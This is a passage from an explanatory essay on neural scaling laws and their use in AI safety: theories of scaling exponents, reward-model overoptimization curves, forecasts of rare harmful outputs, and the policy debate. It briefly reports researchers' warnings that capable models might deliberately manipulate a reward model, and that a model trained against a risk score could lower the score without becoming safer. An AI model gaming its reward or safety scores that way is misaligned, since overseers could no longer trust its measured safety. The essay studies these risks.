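The exponent is 1 for a manifold with 4 dimensions and 0.1 for one with 40. The 2020 exponent for language data, 0.095, would imply about 42 dimensions. The formula should also hold for model size, but the 2020 exponent for model size, 0.076, implies 53.

The predicted exponent of $4/d$ fit well when one network learned to copy another on inputs whose dimension the researchers controlled. The relation was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the image categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, but adding noise to the images changed it a good deal, which suggests that the exponent depends mostly on the inputs.

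### How sudden gains can make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a different mechanism. They suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. Continuing a numbered list might be one. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the $k$-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens

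$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A model that has learned $n$ quanta still makes avoidable errors on the tokens that need the others. Adding up the frequencies of those others gives

$$L - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size $N$, and the reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of examples that use it, $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the reducible loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

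The average loss can therefore fall smoothly even if every skill arrives suddenly. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha = 0.083$ for the Pythia models. At that value, the thousandth quantum helps with about one token in 22,000. If learning it cut the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, anyone testing that skill would see a large change, but the average loss would fall by less than 0.0001 nats.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" uses an artificial task to show that average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills are learned abruptly. The task had 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The average loss roughly followed the predicted power laws, but the loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped.

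The evidence from real language models was weaker. Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest Pythia model's parameters in training, and treated each cluster as a quantum. The theory predicted that cluster sizes would fall off with an exponent of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but also with any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. The loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This fits the theory if most tokens need many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

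### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers did find many jumps hidden by smooth loss curves. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in loss along separate directions in the model's parameter space. In models of arithmetic and English, they found groups of similar examples whose loss changed together, and these groups often corresponded to a recognisable skill. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on a million individual tokens during pretraining and found that the drops were concentrated at widely different times for different tokens. However, the paper shows only examples with a strong signal, and a steep drop doesn't prove that a skill is all-or-nothing.

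The quanta theory has predicted exponents less accurately. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It also underestimates the exponent for data in DeepMind's 2022 fit, where the model-size exponent of 0.34 implies 0.25 for data but the fitted value was 0.28. With the 2024 constants, the prediction is 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37.

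*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises more basic objections. Researchers can identify quanta only after a model has learned them, the clusters they find often don't correspond to recognisable skills, and the theory typically treats skills as independent even though some build on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a theory that includes the quanta model as a limiting case. Under this theory, networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which would give a safety team more warning than sudden jumps would.

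The quanta theory and many others trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, showed that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points with links placed at random, so the data contained no power law. The loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Language may still work as Michaud and colleagues suppose, but a power law in the loss is not in itself evidence that it does. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the 2022 formula for model size and data together often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

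Another explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, but the overlap causes errors. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that these errors are inversely proportional to the network's width, so the exponent for width should be about 1. The measured value for public language models is 0.91 ± 0.04. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a matching exponent isn't enough to identify the cause.

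The most precise success came from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from the idea that more data lets a model use words further back in the text. Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. The random noise in measuring a correlation from $P$ tokens shrinks as $1/\sqrt{P}$. A model can therefore detect correlations up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as $n^{-\gamma}$ with the length of usable context, then

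$$L - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and $\beta$ separately, without fitting anything to the scaling curve. They predicted an exponent of 0.185 for a set of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the results from the models they trained matched both predictions. They say no earlier theory had predicted an exponent for a modern language model trained on natural text. But with their data, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial models can use more than 100,000. The theory also predicts only average loss, not when a model will learn a particular skill.

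### What the policies used

None of the company policies or laws appears to rely on a theory of why scaling laws hold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind cited measured curves, and legislatures set thresholds for the number of operations used in training. This was sensible while the theories conflicted, but nobody could then use theory to predict where the curves would fail.

The quanta theory would also have been an awkward basis for a policy of testing at fixed intervals, because under it dangerous skills could appear suddenly while the loss curve stayed smooth. Michaud and colleagues note, though, that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. On their theory, a skill half as common needs twice as much data. That estimate would be hard to make for planning a cyberattack, which presumably draws on many skills, and no safety team appears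 to have published such a forecast.

Engineers have found more use for the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive network design should scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training repeatedly on limited text.

### Predicting when a reward model stops helping

Safety researchers have also used the method behind scaling laws to study safety problems directly. They fit a simple curve to the results of small experiments and extrapolate from it. One problem they study arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, optimizing too much for its score eventually makes the answers worse.

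Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

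They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the distance $d$ from the original model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

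The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both cases the true score rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would lower the true score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found it accurate. This was a true advance prediction, but the extrapolation was shorter than the range of $n$ suggests, since $d$ grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let the researchers predict the highest true score attainable with a reward model of a given size. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard,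 had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

Developers would have trouble using the formulas in practice. During training, they can see the reward model's score but not the true score, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's score. Their gold standard was also a model, so the experiment left out any difference between what human judges reward and what people want. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that the laws might stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

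The rise and fall in the true score has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements serving as the true score. A quadratic in $d$, the form Gao used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes Gao's study as its closest forerunner, but notes that Gao's study gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data. No company appears to have published a safety decision based on these formulas.

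### Forecasting rare failures

A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and Kaplan was a co-author.

Instead of recording whether a prompt produced a harmful answer, they measured the probability $p$ that it would. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has some small $p$. They took the ten most dangerous prompts in a test and fitted a line relating $-\ln(-\ln p)$ to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt was. Extending the line gives the probability for the worst of $n$ prompts:

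$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 had the same form, with compute in place of the number of prompts. The following numbers are invented, with $k = 0.3$.

| Prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 in 100,000 |
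| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 of the prompts, they forecast each of four models' worst result on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

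The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The study also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. It drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, but real users change their behaviour, particularly if they are trying to get around a safeguard.

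A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reports reliable estimates of the worst case on unseen prompts, but its second set of prompts was only 2.3 times as large as its first.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a serious weakness in Jones's method. They used it to forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. This can happen when the test misses a rare kind of prompt. If 0.3% of prompts use an unusually effective attack, a test of 44 prompts will probably include none of them, while 900 later prompts will almost certainly include at least one. A line fitted to ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to that attack.

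Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and made leaks less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning cut the error about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warned that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

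OpenAI's method estimates failure rates without a scaling law, by replaying real conversations with an unreleased model. When the rate of a type of banned content changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% using OpenAI's existing test prompts. The method can't measure very rare failures, the problem Jones's method was meant to solve. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. But OpenAI's method is more likely to have affected decisions, because the company has started using it in its safety review before releases, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

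### The case for a successful transfer

The best argument for calling scaling laws the clearest case of deep learning science changing safety practice is how widely they have been used. Compute thresholds are in force in the European Union and California, and it is hard to think of another finding about how networks learn that legislatures have turned into a numerical threshold. Three leading AI companies also built compute into their first safety policies, and forecasters used scaling research to estimate when transformative AI might arrive.

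The core finding has also held up unusually well. Researchers corrected the scaling laws' constants and the advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data, but developers can still forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models. Policymakers didn't need to know why these forecasts work to rely on them.

Scaling laws also gave people a reason to prepare for dangerous models before they existed, because the smooth curves made it reasonable to expect that models would keep improving as they grew. Gao and Jones added to this case by applying the same approach to quantities that directly matter for safety.

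### The case against

Critics can reply that policy used only the fact that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, which anyone could have learned by comparing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. A legislature's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would be the same if the 2020 exponent had been 0.10 instead of 0.05. The defenders' best answer is that three models are weak evidence about a fourth, and that a trend over eight orders of magnitude gave much stronger reason to expect the correlation to continue. The objection is also weaker against company policies based on effective compute, which in principle needed a fitted curve.

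Scaling laws were first used to improve capabilities. Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind all studied them to build better models, and Barkeshli and colleagues say the laws' practical impact has been in pretraining. Scaling laws could still have changed safety practice, since a finding can serve both purposes, but any benefit to safety has to be weighed against the faster progress they made possible.

The most damaging objection is that using scaling laws for safety assumed that loss predicts capability, which nobody had established. The laws predicted loss correctly, but Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Defenders can say that regular testing was meant to make precise forecasts unnecessary, but choosing a fourfold interval between tests rather than a twofold or tenfold one was still an implicit forecast.

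Much of the disagreement is about how closely a decision must depend on the science to count as an example of its influence. The main decisions based on a fitted curve were the companies' test intervals, which all three companies had dropped within two and a half years of Anthropic's first policy. The legal thresholds also count if it is enough that scaling laws persuaded people that compute matters.
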